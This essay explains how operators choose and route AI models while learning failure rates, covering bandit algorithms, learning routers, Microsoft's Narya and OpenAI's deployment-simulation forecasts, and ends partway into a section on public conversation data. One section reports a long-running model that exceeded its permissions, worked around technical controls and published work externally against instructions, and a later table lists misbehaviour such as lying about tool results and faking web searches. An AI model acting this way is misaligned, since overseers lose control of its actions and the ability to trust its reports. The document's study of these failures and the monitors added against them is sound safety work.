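# Learning how often and how badly AI models fail while deciding where to deploy them

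## The decision problem and what the operator does not know

An organisation that uses artificial intelligence to answer customers, check invoices or write software can usually choose among several AI models. Most of these are large language models, programs that take a written request and produce text, code or instructions for other software. The models differ in price and none is best at everything, so a person or organisation, here called the operator, has to decide which model gets which task. In a large system, the operator leaves routine choices to a router, software that sends each incoming task to one of several models.

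Every AI model sometimes fails, and before using one, the operator doesn't know how often it will fail on a given kind of task or how bad a failure will be. Using the model is one way to find out, but the operator bears the consequences of any failures along the way. Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines can only discover which pays best by playing them. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the subject to work that Thompson published in 1933, motivated by clinical trials, in which a doctor has to treat the next patient while still finding out which treatment works.

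### What a failure costs on average

Tasks arrive one at a time. For each, the operator either picks a model or abstains, leaving the task undone or giving it to a person. The choice results in a loss, which may be zero, ten dollars of a clerk's time to redo the work, or the cost of a lawsuit. A deployment strategy is a rule that specifies, for every possible task, whether to abstain or which model, or random mix of models, to use.

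To compare models the operator needs a number for each. The natural one is the failure payoff, the expected loss from giving a task to a model. For a model m and a task x it is

L(m, x) = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

where each p is the probability of one kind of failure when m handles x, and each c is the cost of that failure. Abstaining has a payoff too, since work left undone has a price and so does the person who does it instead.

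Regulators and engineers both define risk by the probability of harm and its severity. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions for the EU's AI Act, combines the two without saying how. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, multiplies them to get expected damage in euros per year. Injuries, deaths and ecological damage can be included once somebody has put a price on them. That pricing deserves some suspicion, because an operator who prices a leaked medical file at $500 instead of $50,000 may change the ranking of the models without learning anything about them.

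Adding up losses into a single total also loses information. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a risk as a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and its consequence. The failure payoff is the sum of likelihood times consequence over such a list. Losing fifty cents on every task gives the same total as losing $100,000 on one task in 200,000, but an operator would notice the first within minutes and could take far longer to notice the second.

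Research on routers mostly uses the word "cost" for something else, namely the price of calling a model. Juneja, Joe-Wong and Yağan (2026), in *Cost-Ordered Feasibility for Multi-Armed Bandits with Cost Subsidy*, treat that price as known in advance (it can vary by orders of magnitude between models) and the quality of the answers as unknown. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, combine the two into one reward for each request:

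reward = (weight on quality × score) − (weight on price × price)

The score runs from 0 to 1, the price is rescaled and capped at 1, and the weights express how much the user cares about each. The formula does not include the consequences of a wrong answer, so a wrong answer to a quiz question and a wrong dose on a prescription could both score zero. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router for production use that also deducts "operational penalties", which could include the consequences of a failure if someone can quantify them.

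### Two models and a misleading record

Suppose an operator has two models, A and B, and all the tasks are of one kind.

| Model | Kind of failure | How often | Cost | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary | 1 in 100 | $10 | $0.10 |
| B | ordinary | 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $0.01 |
| B | severe | 1 in 200,000 | $100,000 | $0.50 |

A severe failure costs far more than the gain from an ordinary task. A has no severe failures, and its failure payoff is $0.10 a task. B's is $0.01 + $0.50 = $0.51, about five times worse.

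The operator has only a record of what happened, not this table. Say that each model has handled 10,000 tasks. A has failed about 100 times, which cost about $1,000. B has had about ten ordinary failures, which cost about $100. The chance that B has had no severe failure in 10,000 tasks is (1 − 1/200,000) raised to the power 10,000, or about 95%. In that case B looks ten times better than A, and the operator moves the work to it.

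The twentieth case is hardly more informative. One severe failure in 10,000 tasks raises B's average loss to about $10.01 a task, roughly twenty times the true figure of 51 cents. The average measured over 10,000 tasks will therefore be near one cent or above ten dollars, and almost never close to 51 cents.

The option to abstain adds to the confusion. If leaving a task undone costs $0.30, the operator should prefer A to abstaining and abstaining to B. But from the likely record, an operator who reads the log carefully and makes no arithmetic errors would rank B first, A second and abstaining last.

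### Regret and bandit feedback

Regret measures what ignorance has cost. It is the total loss suffered minus the loss of the best strategy that the operator could have followed with full knowledge. With failure payoffs in hand it is

R(T) = Σₜ [ L(aₜ, xₜ) − L(aₜ*, xₜ) ]

where the sum runs over tasks t = 1 to T, aₜ is the choice that the operator made on task t, and aₜ* is the choice with the lowest failure payoff for that task. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the same definition for the simpler case in which all rounds are alike, with rewards in place of losses. Sending 10,000 tasks to B when A was available produces a regret of 10,000 × $0.41, or $4,100. Sending them to A produces none.

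Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that regret can also be measured against whichever option did best on the rounds as they actually turned out. In this example, that usually gives the opposite answer. B will probably have no severe failure in 10,000 tasks, in which case it would have cost about $900 less than A, and an operator who stuck with A would have a regret of that amount. The formula above instead averages over possible outcomes, so it doesn't count avoiding a risk as a mistake just because the failure happened not to occur.

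Regret in this sense is useful for judging strategies in theory, but the operator can't compute it because it depends on payoffs the operator doesn't know. The usual test is whether R(T)/T shrinks towards zero as T grows, so that the average loss per task approaches the best possible. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) also apply this test in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*.

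The operator gets bandit feedback, which means seeing only the outcome of the model that was used. A news site is in the same position when it shows a reader one headline and finds out only whether the reader clicked on that one. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that one therefore cannot directly assess the quality of an action that one does not take. Learning would be much easier with what Slivkins calls full feedback, which would show how every model would have done on every task. An investor who buys one stock in the morning has full feedback, because they can look up all the others in the evening.

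Wei and colleagues point out that developers train most routers on data that include every candidate model's result for every request. The operator stops getting such complete data once the router is in use. In principle, the operator could keep running all the models on each task and comparing them, at several times the price. This does not help with tasks such as sending a payment or deleting a file, where the action itself causes the loss. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) fills the gaps with predicted rewards for some of the models that did not get the task, but these predictions are only as good as the older data or comparisons between models they are based on. Abstaining provides even less information. Liaw and Plaut (2025) note in *Learning When Not to Learn* that an agent that abstains from a task learns nothing about what would have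 happened if it had acted.

An operator who always uses the model that has done best so far can get stuck with a worse one. Foster and Rakhlin show this with two options. Option 1 always gives a reward of ½. Option 2 gives 1 three times out of four and otherwise 0, so its average reward is ¾. The learner tries each once and from then on takes the one with the higher observed average. One time in four, the single trial of Option 2 gives 0, and the learner chooses Option 1 forever. It then loses an average of ¼ per round and never corrects the mistake, because it sees no more results from Option 2. Under full feedback, it would keep seeing those results and would eventually switch.

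The remedy is exploration, which means using a model partly to learn about it, even though another looks better on present evidence. Exploration can lead to worse results, because the model that looks worse often is worse. For every task, the operator must therefore choose between learning more and using what it already knows. Algorithms for learning from use differ in how they limit exploration.

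The problem with A and B is different. The operator is already using the worse model, B, and sees every one of its outcomes, but still has no reason to switch. More trials of A would not help, because A's record was already accurate. An operator who stays with B until its first severe failure waits 200,000 tasks on average and by then has lost about $102,000, compared with $20,000 with A.

### Why these payoffs are hard to learn

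The basic bandit problem in Slivkins's book assumes a fixed set of options. It also assumes that each reward lies between 0 and 1, comes from a distribution that depends only on the option chosen, and reaches the learner in the same round. These simplifying assumptions all fit deployed AI models poorly.

Dividing all losses by $100,000 brings B's within the bounds of 0 to 1, so the theory formally applies, but the difference between A and B that the operator has to detect is then only about four millionths per task. The problem arises when failures are both rare and severe, because rare, minor failures hardly matter and common, severe ones show up within a day. For example, a driver who reads messages at the wheel may get home safely night after night, but those trips are mostly evidence about ordinary trips, and the danger is in the rare crash. Liaw and Plaut add that nearly all of the theory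 assumes a learner can recover from any error, and they give a fatal crash as an example of an error that later good driving cannot offset.

Operators of general-purpose models also face an open-ended task space, a set of possible tasks too large and changeable to list. New kinds of task keep arriving. A shop's help desk may handle questions about deliveries and returns for years, until a product recall fills the queue with questions that nobody has asked before. Each failure payoff is specific to one model and one kind of task, so the evidence is divided among many pairings. If 10,000 tasks fall evenly into 500 kinds and the operator splits each kind evenly between two models, each pairing has a record of only ten tasks. That is too few to measure even A's ordinary failures, let alone B's severe ones, unless results on one kind of task help predict results on another.

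An operator may also learn of failures late, whereas the textbook problem assumes that the outcome of each round arrives before the next begins. A person who has a model fill in a tax return in April may not hear of a mistake until the tax office writes two years later, and until then the return counts as a success. If an operator sends a model 10,000 tasks a month and errors take six months to surface, it will have sent the same model about 60,000 more tasks before the first complaint arrives.

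Interaction is probably the hardest feature to fit into the formula, because the loss from one model's mistake depends on what other models and people do. Suppose one program reads a supplier's invoices as dollars when they are in pounds, and a second program pays any invoice whose sums add up. A human bookkeeper would have caught the first program's mistake, and the second program is harmless as long as the invoices are right. Together, they pay the wrong amount every month. L(m, x) then depends on more than the model and the task, so an operator who tests each program alone and adds up the results will get the wrong total.

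### Four views of what to do

People who work on the problem have proposed four broad answers.

The most direct approach is to learn from deployment: deploy the models, record what goes wrong, and shift tasks towards whichever model turns out to lose least. Another is to estimate the failure payoffs before release, using tests in which a failure hurts nobody, and to choose the deployment strategy from those estimates. A more cautious approach, which Liaw and Plaut take, is to abstain rather than explore wherever a failure might be irreparable, meaning that no later good performance could make up for the loss. The last approach is to assume something like the rigged casino that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe, where the owner sets each machine's payout and may do so maliciously, and to choose the strategy whose worst case is least bad. This may be a mixed strategy, in which the operator chooses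 among models at random with fixed probabilities.

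## Learning from deployment

Real tasks are the only fully representative test of a model. A test set is based on someone's guess about what people will ask, and it goes out of date as the people and the models change. In deployment, tasks arrive in the proportions the operator will have to handle, with typing errors, missing attachments and live bank accounts, and failures have real consequences.

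Engineers at Microsoft came to this view through experience. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, by Levy, Yao and colleagues, describes a system that deals with failing machines in Azure, the company's cloud service. They found it extremely hard to estimate the effect of a repair without trying it on machines in use, because the effect depends on the network, the hardware, what customers are running and much else.

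A small experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment*, McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli (2025) split US census records into eight consecutive portions. After each portion, they trained a new model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and they compared ways of choosing which model to use next. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of high earners and the share of low earners it classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Always using the newest model scored 0.592, and choosing by results on older data scored 0.600. Four methods that learned from results on incoming data scored between 0.612 and 0.657.

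A/B testing did best of the four methods. It runs the old and new models on the same sample of new cases, and the better one takes over. The other three methods were bandit algorithms. They may have done worse partly because A/B testing used both models' results on each sampled case, while the bandits used only one. The bandits also counted a reward only when the score improved on the previous batch, so a steadily good model got little reward. The experiment therefore supports learning from live results more than it supports bandit algorithms.

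### UCB1 and Thompson sampling

What the algorithms add is a guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero. UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound") achieves this by giving every model the benefit of the doubt. Before each task it computes a score for each model:

score = average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Each result lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. Here t is the number of tasks all the models have handled so far, and n is the number this model has handled. The square root is the confidence width, a margin of error that narrows as the model's record grows. The model with the highest score gets the task. An operator who counts losses instead of successes subtracts the width and picks the model with the lowest score.

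Suppose that model C has succeeded at nine of ten tasks and model D at three of four. C's average is 0.90 and D's is 0.75. With t = 14, C's width is 0.73 and D's is 1.15, so C scores 1.63 and D scores 1.90. D gets the next task although its record is worse, because four tasks are too few to estimate its success rate well. If D fails that task and the one after it, its score drops to 1.46, below C's 1.64, and C gets the next task.

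Thompson sampling makes the same choice using random draws. It keeps a probability distribution over each model's true success rate, often a Beta distribution. Each model starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second, so C now has Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 83%, and D has Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 67%. The algorithm draws one random success rate from each distribution and gives the task to the model with the higher draw.

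D wins that draw 3 times in 14, or about 21% of the time. If D gets the task and fails, its distribution becomes Beta(4, 3), and its chance of getting the next one falls to about 10%. If it succeeds, the chance rises to about 27%. If a model keeps failing, its chance of getting a task shrinks but never reaches zero, so the operator doesn't have to decide when to stop testing it.

Levy and colleagues tried both approaches and chose Thompson sampling, because they found it easier to explain and its probabilities change gradually. In the version with the Beta distribution, however, every failure adds one to the second parameter, whether it cost $10 or $100,000. An operator who wants to learn how much failures cost needs a distribution over costs instead.

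### What the guarantees promise

Suppose that the true averages of two models differ by Δ. After T tasks, UCB1's expected regret is at most

8 ln T / Δ

plus a small constant. This is the logarithmic bound. If Δ is 0.1, it comes to about 740 after 10,000 tasks and about 1,100 after a million. Always using the worse model would produce a regret of 1,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second. The guarantee is therefore not worth much early on, but over a million tasks the average regret is at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

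When the gap Δ is tiny, it hardly matters which model gets the work, because regret can never exceed Δ × T, even though 8 ln T / Δ becomes very large. The worst gap is the one at which these two limits are equal. Setting 8 ln T / Δ = Δ × T gives Δ = √(8 ln T / T), and the regret is then at most √(8 T ln T), again plus a small constant. With K models, this square-root bound grows like √(K T ln T), however small the gaps are. Dividing by T, the average regret per task shrinks roughly like 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

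Slivkins's textbook proves bounds of both kinds. It also shows that no algorithm can guarantee much better than the square-root rate when the gaps are unknown, so an operator who finds UCB1 slow can't expect another algorithm to be much faster without knowing more about the models.

Both bounds assume that each result lies between 0 and 1. The confidence width relies on this, because an average over n results can only be trusted to within √(2 ln t / n) if no single result can move it far. If losses can reach $100,000, the width has to be 100,000 times larger. Take models A and B from the earlier example, after 10,000 tasks each. Their measured averages are about ten cents and one cent a task, and the width around each is about $4,450. UCB1 would go on dividing the work almost evenly between them for billions of tasks. (If losses have no upper limit, there is no width to compute.)

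This answer is at least correct, since the record of A and B doesn't show which is better. An operator could instead scale the width to the largest loss seen so far, say $10. The algorithm would then learn much faster, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Predicting loss from the task

UCB1 and basic Thompson sampling learn one average per model, but failure payoffs also depend on the kind of task. LinUCB accounts for this by predicting the result from features of the task. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes the method for quality scores. For losses, it works as follows.

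1. The router turns the task into a list of numbers, x. These might record its length, its language and whether it contains code.
2. For each model, the router keeps a list of weights, θ, and predicts a loss of θ·x, the sum of each feature times its weight.
3. It subtracts a confidence width, α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), and gives the task to the model with the lowest result. The matrix A summarises the features of the tasks that this model has already handled, and α sets how much the router explores.
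4. After seeing the loss, it updates A and the weights for the model it used.

The weights come from ridge regression, which fits a line to past results while pulling the weights slightly towards zero. The width is large when the model has rarely handled tasks like x, even if it has handled many others.

Suppose each task is either a letter, x = (1, 0), or a piece of code, x = (0, 1), and the pull towards zero counts as one extra task with no loss. Model E has handled 99 letters and 3 pieces of code, so its width is α/√100 for letters and α/√4 for code. If its three code tasks cost $2 in total, its predicted loss on code is 2/4, or $0.50. Model F has handled 99 pieces of code at a total cost of $40, so its predicted loss is $0.40. The score is the predicted loss minus the width. With α set to $0.40, E scores 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 and F scores 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36. The router sends the next piece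 of code to E, despite its higher predicted loss, because E has handled so little code that the estimate is still uncertain. A router using plain UCB1 would count E's letters and code together and so understate this uncertainty.

In practice, tasks share features, so a result on one task also changes the predictions for others. This speeds up learning if the tasks are actually related. Linear methods of this kind also have regret bounds that grow roughly with √T, provided the expected loss is a weighted sum of the features.

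### Routers that learn while they work

Router operators also have to deal with new models that keep appearing, a limit on how many models they can keep available at once, and a limited budget. *Keeping Up with the Models* (Li and Li, 2025) presents StageRoute, an algorithm designed for these conditions, which divides the stream of requests into stages of equal length.

At the start of each stage, StageRoute chooses which models to deploy. For each model, it computes a high estimate of quality (the average plus a confidence width) and a low estimate of price (the average minus a width). Based on these estimates, it then looks for the set of models, up to the permitted number, that would give the highest quality within the budget. Models that have been tried less have larger widths, which makes them more likely to be chosen.

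During the stage, StageRoute routes each request to one of the models in service. It solves a smaller optimisation problem to get a probability for each model, for example 40% for one and 60% for another. The probabilities must keep the average price within budget and give no model more than its permitted share. StageRoute then picks a model at random with those probabilities, observes the quality and price, and updates its estimates.

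Li and Li show that its regret grows like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, given enough stages and enough places for models. Ignoring constants too, regret over a million requests would be 10,000 at this rate, compared with 1,000 at a rate of √T. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in their setting, where the best model keeps changing and each change starts a new search. Limited places slow the search further, since an operator with 15 models and three places needs at least five stages to try each model once.

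StageRoute was tested in a simulation with 15 models, using quality scores from Arena, a ranking based on votes by people who compare two models' answers. The simulation ran for 10,000 requests, with six models available at the start and another added every 1,000 requests. StageRoute was compared with an oracle that knew every model's true quality and price, and with a greedy rule that kept the models with the highest ratio of estimated quality to estimated price. When up to six models could be deployed at once and the selection was updated every 250 requests, StageRoute came close to the oracle and had much lower regret than the greedy rule. Its advantage over the greedy rule was largest when only a few models could be deployed, and both methods did well when the limit was ten.

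In a second test, StageRoute beat the greedy rule by a wider margin. This test used RouterBench, a collection of 36,497 requests with recorded answers, scores and prices from 11 models. Li and Li plot these comparisons as curves without giving percentages, and neither baseline was another published learning router, so it is hard to judge how much an operator would gain from using StageRoute.

StageRoute also ignores the content of each request and learns one average per model. Li and Li acknowledge that, as a consequence, any routing policy can have regret that grows in proportion to T if there are more distinct kinds of task than places for models. The average regret then never shrinks to zero. An operator with an open-ended task space should expect to be in this position.

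ParetoBandit uses LinUCB and so does look at the request. Taberner-Miller turns each request into 26 numbers and gives each model the score

predicted quality + confidence width − (price weight × price)

The price weight rises when recent spending exceeds the operator's ceiling on the average price per request, and falls again when spending drops. The router also counts older results less, which helps when a provider changes a model without announcing it. With the standard setting, a result from 333 requests ago counts 37% as much as a new one, and a result from 1,000 requests ago about 5%. But severe failures are discounted just as fast, so a failure that happens once in 200,000 tasks will count for almost nothing long before the next one.

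The tests used three models and 1,824 requests from nine public benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B cost $0.000029 per request, Mistral-Large $0.00053, and Gemini-2.5-Pro about $0.015. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had graded every answer from 0 to 1 in advance. ParetoBandit reached 92% of Gemini's quality at an average price of $0.00023 per request, about 2% of Gemini's price.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because Mistral-Large alone averaged 0.923, against Gemini's 0.932, for less than 4% of the price. With no effective limit on spending, the router achieved 96.4% of the score of an oracle that always picked the best answer, or about 0.928. It would have scored slightly higher by sending everything to Gemini. Routing saved money in these tests but didn't improve quality much.

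In a test with changing conditions, Taberner-Miller made Gemini almost free for 608 requests and then restored its price. Afterward, ParetoBandit spent 0.95 to 1.04 times its spending ceiling, while a version with the same memory but no spending control spent 4 to 5.5 times the ceiling.

In another test, Mistral-Large's score fell to 0.75 while its price stayed the same, so the router could detect the problem only from the grades. At the middle budget, the router cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50%, which still left half the requests going to a model that was by then worse on average than the cheapest one. After Mistral had recovered, quality over the last 608 requests reached 97.5% of its earlier level.

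When a fourth model was added, the router sent it 20 requests unconditionally and then used the scores to choose between models. When the new model was good and cheap, the router adopted it within about 142 requests in all 80 trials. When it was bad, the router dropped it every time. In a live service, customers would receive the answers to those first 20 requests even if the model was bad.

All of these results came from replaying recorded answers. Taberner-Miller notes that the router has not been tested with noisy or sparse human feedback, or with random delays. The theoretical regret bounds no longer apply, because the changes that make the router practical break their assumptions. The only evidence that it controls spending is therefore experimental.

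### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI tried a learning router on a far larger scale. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave ChatGPT users several models and a router that sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons at length. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the company continuously trained the router on when users switched models, how often they preferred certain responses, and measured correctness. The *GPT-5 system card* lists the same signals and adds that OpenAI planned to merge the models into one in the near future.

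Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained early on about degraded performance, which many of them blamed on the router. In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic routing for users of the free and $5 versions and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, describes that model as the fastest and cheapest in its series. According to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025), OpenAI said the change would give users more control over which model they use.

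This history is weak evidence about whether the router had learned to choose well, because a company can withdraw an accurate router if people dislike it or it costs too much. The choice of signals is better evidence. People switch models when an answer looks wrong, slow or lazy, but somebody who believes a confident, false answer about a drug interaction has no reason to switch and may even rate the answer highly. Measured correctness could catch such an error, but only on questions whose answers OpenAI can check.

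### What the routers count as a loss

A fair objection to learning from deployment is that routers learn to improve answer quality and reduce price, but rarely measure severe harm. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) comes closer than most work to the operator's own judgment. Its algorithm helps a person choose one model for long-term use, say in a small clinic, by repeatedly showing two models' answers to the same request and asking which is better. But a preference between two answers doesn't reflect what happens when somebody acts on one of them.

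| Study or system | What counts as a good or bad result | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|
| McClendon and colleagues, census test | Correct predictions of earnings | Replayed records |
| Li and Li, StageRoute | Arena ratings or correct answers, within a budget | Simulation and replayed answers |
| Taberner-Miller, ParetoBandit | Grades from another language model, within a price ceiling | Replayed answers |
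| Nguyen and colleagues, CUPID | The user's preference between two answers | Experiments with models and people |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 router | Switches between models, preferences, measured correctness | ChatGPT users |

In every row, a harmful answer affects the total only as much as an ordinary bad one. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 5,000 requests and DeepSeek-R1 grades it zero every time, the model's average falls by at most 0.0002. The difference between Mistral-Large and Gemini in ParetoBandit's tests was about 45 times as large, at 0.009, and the router could treat them as near equivalents.

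Defenders of learning from use can reply that the fault is in the data, not the method. UCB1 and LinUCB work with any number the operator supplies, so someone who records the cost of each failure can use that instead of a grade. I found no example of this among the routers above, but engineers have done something similar with machines.

### Repairing machines at Microsoft

Narya, the system that Levy and colleagues describe, started running in Azure in June 2019. Each physical machine in Azure runs several virtual machines, which customers rent as if they were separate computers. When Narya predicts that a physical machine will soon fail, it chooses whether to move the virtual machines elsewhere while they run, restart the underlying software, stop putting new customers on the machine, send it for repair, or do nothing. Before Narya, Microsoft followed one fixed plan for all such machines.

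Narya counts each interruption to a customer's virtual machine during an observation period of 10 to 30 days as a loss. It includes interruptions on the machines that customers were moved to, so a repair that only shifts the problem to them doesn't look successful. Narya runs an A/B test of the possible actions for some kinds of predicted failure and uses Thompson sampling for others. The Thompson sampling uses a distribution over the number of interruptions instead of a success rate, and gives recent observations more weight.

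In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the kinds of failure it covered by an estimated 26% compared with the fixed plan. Always taking the best action would have reduced them by an estimated 35%. The 26% combines A/B tests and Thompson sampling, so it doesn't measure the bandit algorithm alone. Levy and colleagues estimated from the logs that using the bandit instead of the A/B tests in February and March would have led to 14.4% fewer interruptions, but nobody ran that comparison live.

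Narya also revealed mistakes the engineers hadn't expected. For one disk error, offline tests suggested that restarting the host software would help. The engineers tried it on 51 machines in production, and it failed on all of them because they didn't meet the conditions for a restart. In another case, the best action changed in spring 2020 for reasons the engineers couldn't identify, and the bandit switched to the new one anyway.

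Levy and colleagues restricted the algorithm's exploration. They banned certain actions for certain failures, ignored the algorithm's recommendations until it had enough observations, and set minimum and maximum probabilities for the actions. When they simulated the disk-error case without these safeguards, the algorithm settled on a single action in 27% of runs, and in about a fifth of those runs that action was the worst one.

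So learning from deployment can reduce harm to customers, at least under conditions like Narya's. Interruptions are common enough to count, they resemble one another, and most show up within a month. Narya also gets data when it does nothing, because the machine then either fails or keeps running, whereas an operator who decides not to use a language model learns nothing about it. An interruption is also a modest loss compared with a wrong drug dose.

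### What limited use can reveal

People can also learn from deployment without a bandit algorithm, by giving a model to a few users and studying what goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which this worked. The company let some of its staff use a model that can work unaided for very long periods, and they saw kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. In pursuing its task, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions, and it worked around technical controls that had stopped earlier models. Some of its individual steps looked acceptable even though the whole sequence wasn't.

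OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep following its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. It also made the model's actions easier for users to inspect. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

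An average over tasks would have been a poor guide here. One incident only slightly lowers the model's average in UCB1, but an engineer who reads the log can discover a whole class of failures that nobody had thought to test for. This is probably the best argument for learning about severe failures from use, since a single case may be enough, provided that the first case is survivable.

The evidence is still limited. The account comes from the company that built the model and doesn't give the number of runs or incidents, so an operator couldn't calculate a failure payoff from it. The repeated situations were also ones in which the model had already misbehaved, so they are better evidence of the safeguards working on known problems than of what will happen with new ones.

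Limiting access reduced the possible losses but did not eliminate them. In one incident, the model published work outside the company despite instructions to share it only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several outsiders had already seen the work and used it in their own.

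## Estimating failure rates before release

A failure in a test usually wastes little more than computing time. An operator can let a model wreck a database built for the test, restore it, and give the next model the same task. If OpenAI had first run its long-running model in a sealed copy of the company's network, the work the model published would not have reached the public.

Testing also provides full feedback, because every candidate model can attempt every task and nobody has to act on the results. Since only the final choice of model affects customers, the operator can safely keep testing a model that looks worse or pick tasks that are likely to go wrong.

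Tests may not resemble real use, especially when their writers choose questions because they are difficult. Tests are also far smaller than the deployments they are supposed to predict, so they can easily miss a rare failure.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. It announced the method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes its five steps.

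1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. For each known kind, have a grading model check every reply against a fixed description. The share of replies that show the misbehaviour is the forecast.
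5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

If the graders find that 20 of 100,000 regenerated replies misreport what a tool returned, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. Each such rate is one of the probabilities in the failure payoff, but the operator still has to estimate how bad each kind of failure would be.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, and a model that recognises one might behave better. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real use. It chose "test" for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests.

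OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims to have finished work. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 7.

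An operator considering a new model may mainly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine categories of disallowed content. Over three changes of model, the real failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the existing tests in 7. Three of the existing tests' six misses were on extremism, where those tests produced no failures in any model and so showed no change.

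In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the existing tests 9 times. The simulation therefore did better only when changes were large, though those are the changes an operator most needs to know about. Two of the three comparisons were also retrospective, so the researchers could have known the real rates when they made those forecasts.

GPT-5.4 provided a stricter test because the researchers registered their forecasts before its release. After the release, they revised the forecasts because they had improved the simulation, but they hadn't yet looked at the real rates. They had predicted that the simulation would beat the simple assumption that the new model would fail exactly as often as the last one.

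The results did not support this. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall average score was no better than the simple rule's (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. Four of the categories show why (rates are per 100,000 replies).

| Misbehaviour | Last model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
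|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the simpler rule missed completely. But its forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast implied that this behavior would almost disappear, but the rate more than tripled.

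The simulation was closer than the simple rule in eight of the eleven categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. An operator can't use this pattern to choose between the two methods without knowing in advance which rates will change by that much.

### Where the simulation's errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, or because people send the new model different requests. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its real use. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any difference in failure rates had to come from the simulation. To measure the effect of changed requests, they compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2.

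The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software serving customers, which they have since fixed.

That is encouraging, since a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what users will do. However, the comparison involved two similar models released a few months apart. If a new model gains the ability to book flights, people will ask it to, and the old conversations will contain few such requests.

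Simulation is also harder for models that use tools. Letting an unreleased model edit live files or send network requests could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. In a study that drew on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers then asked a third model to pick the real session from pairs containing one real and one simulated session. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, and past tool responses, among other aids.

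None of this helps much with very rare failures. OpenAI says that the method, as used in these experiments, can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Model B's severe failure from the first example is right at that limit. A larger simulation could measure rarer failures, but a failure ten times rarer needs about ten times as many replies, and the cost rises in proportion.

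### Using public conversations instead

Few people outside the large AI companies have millions of recent conversations to replay, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

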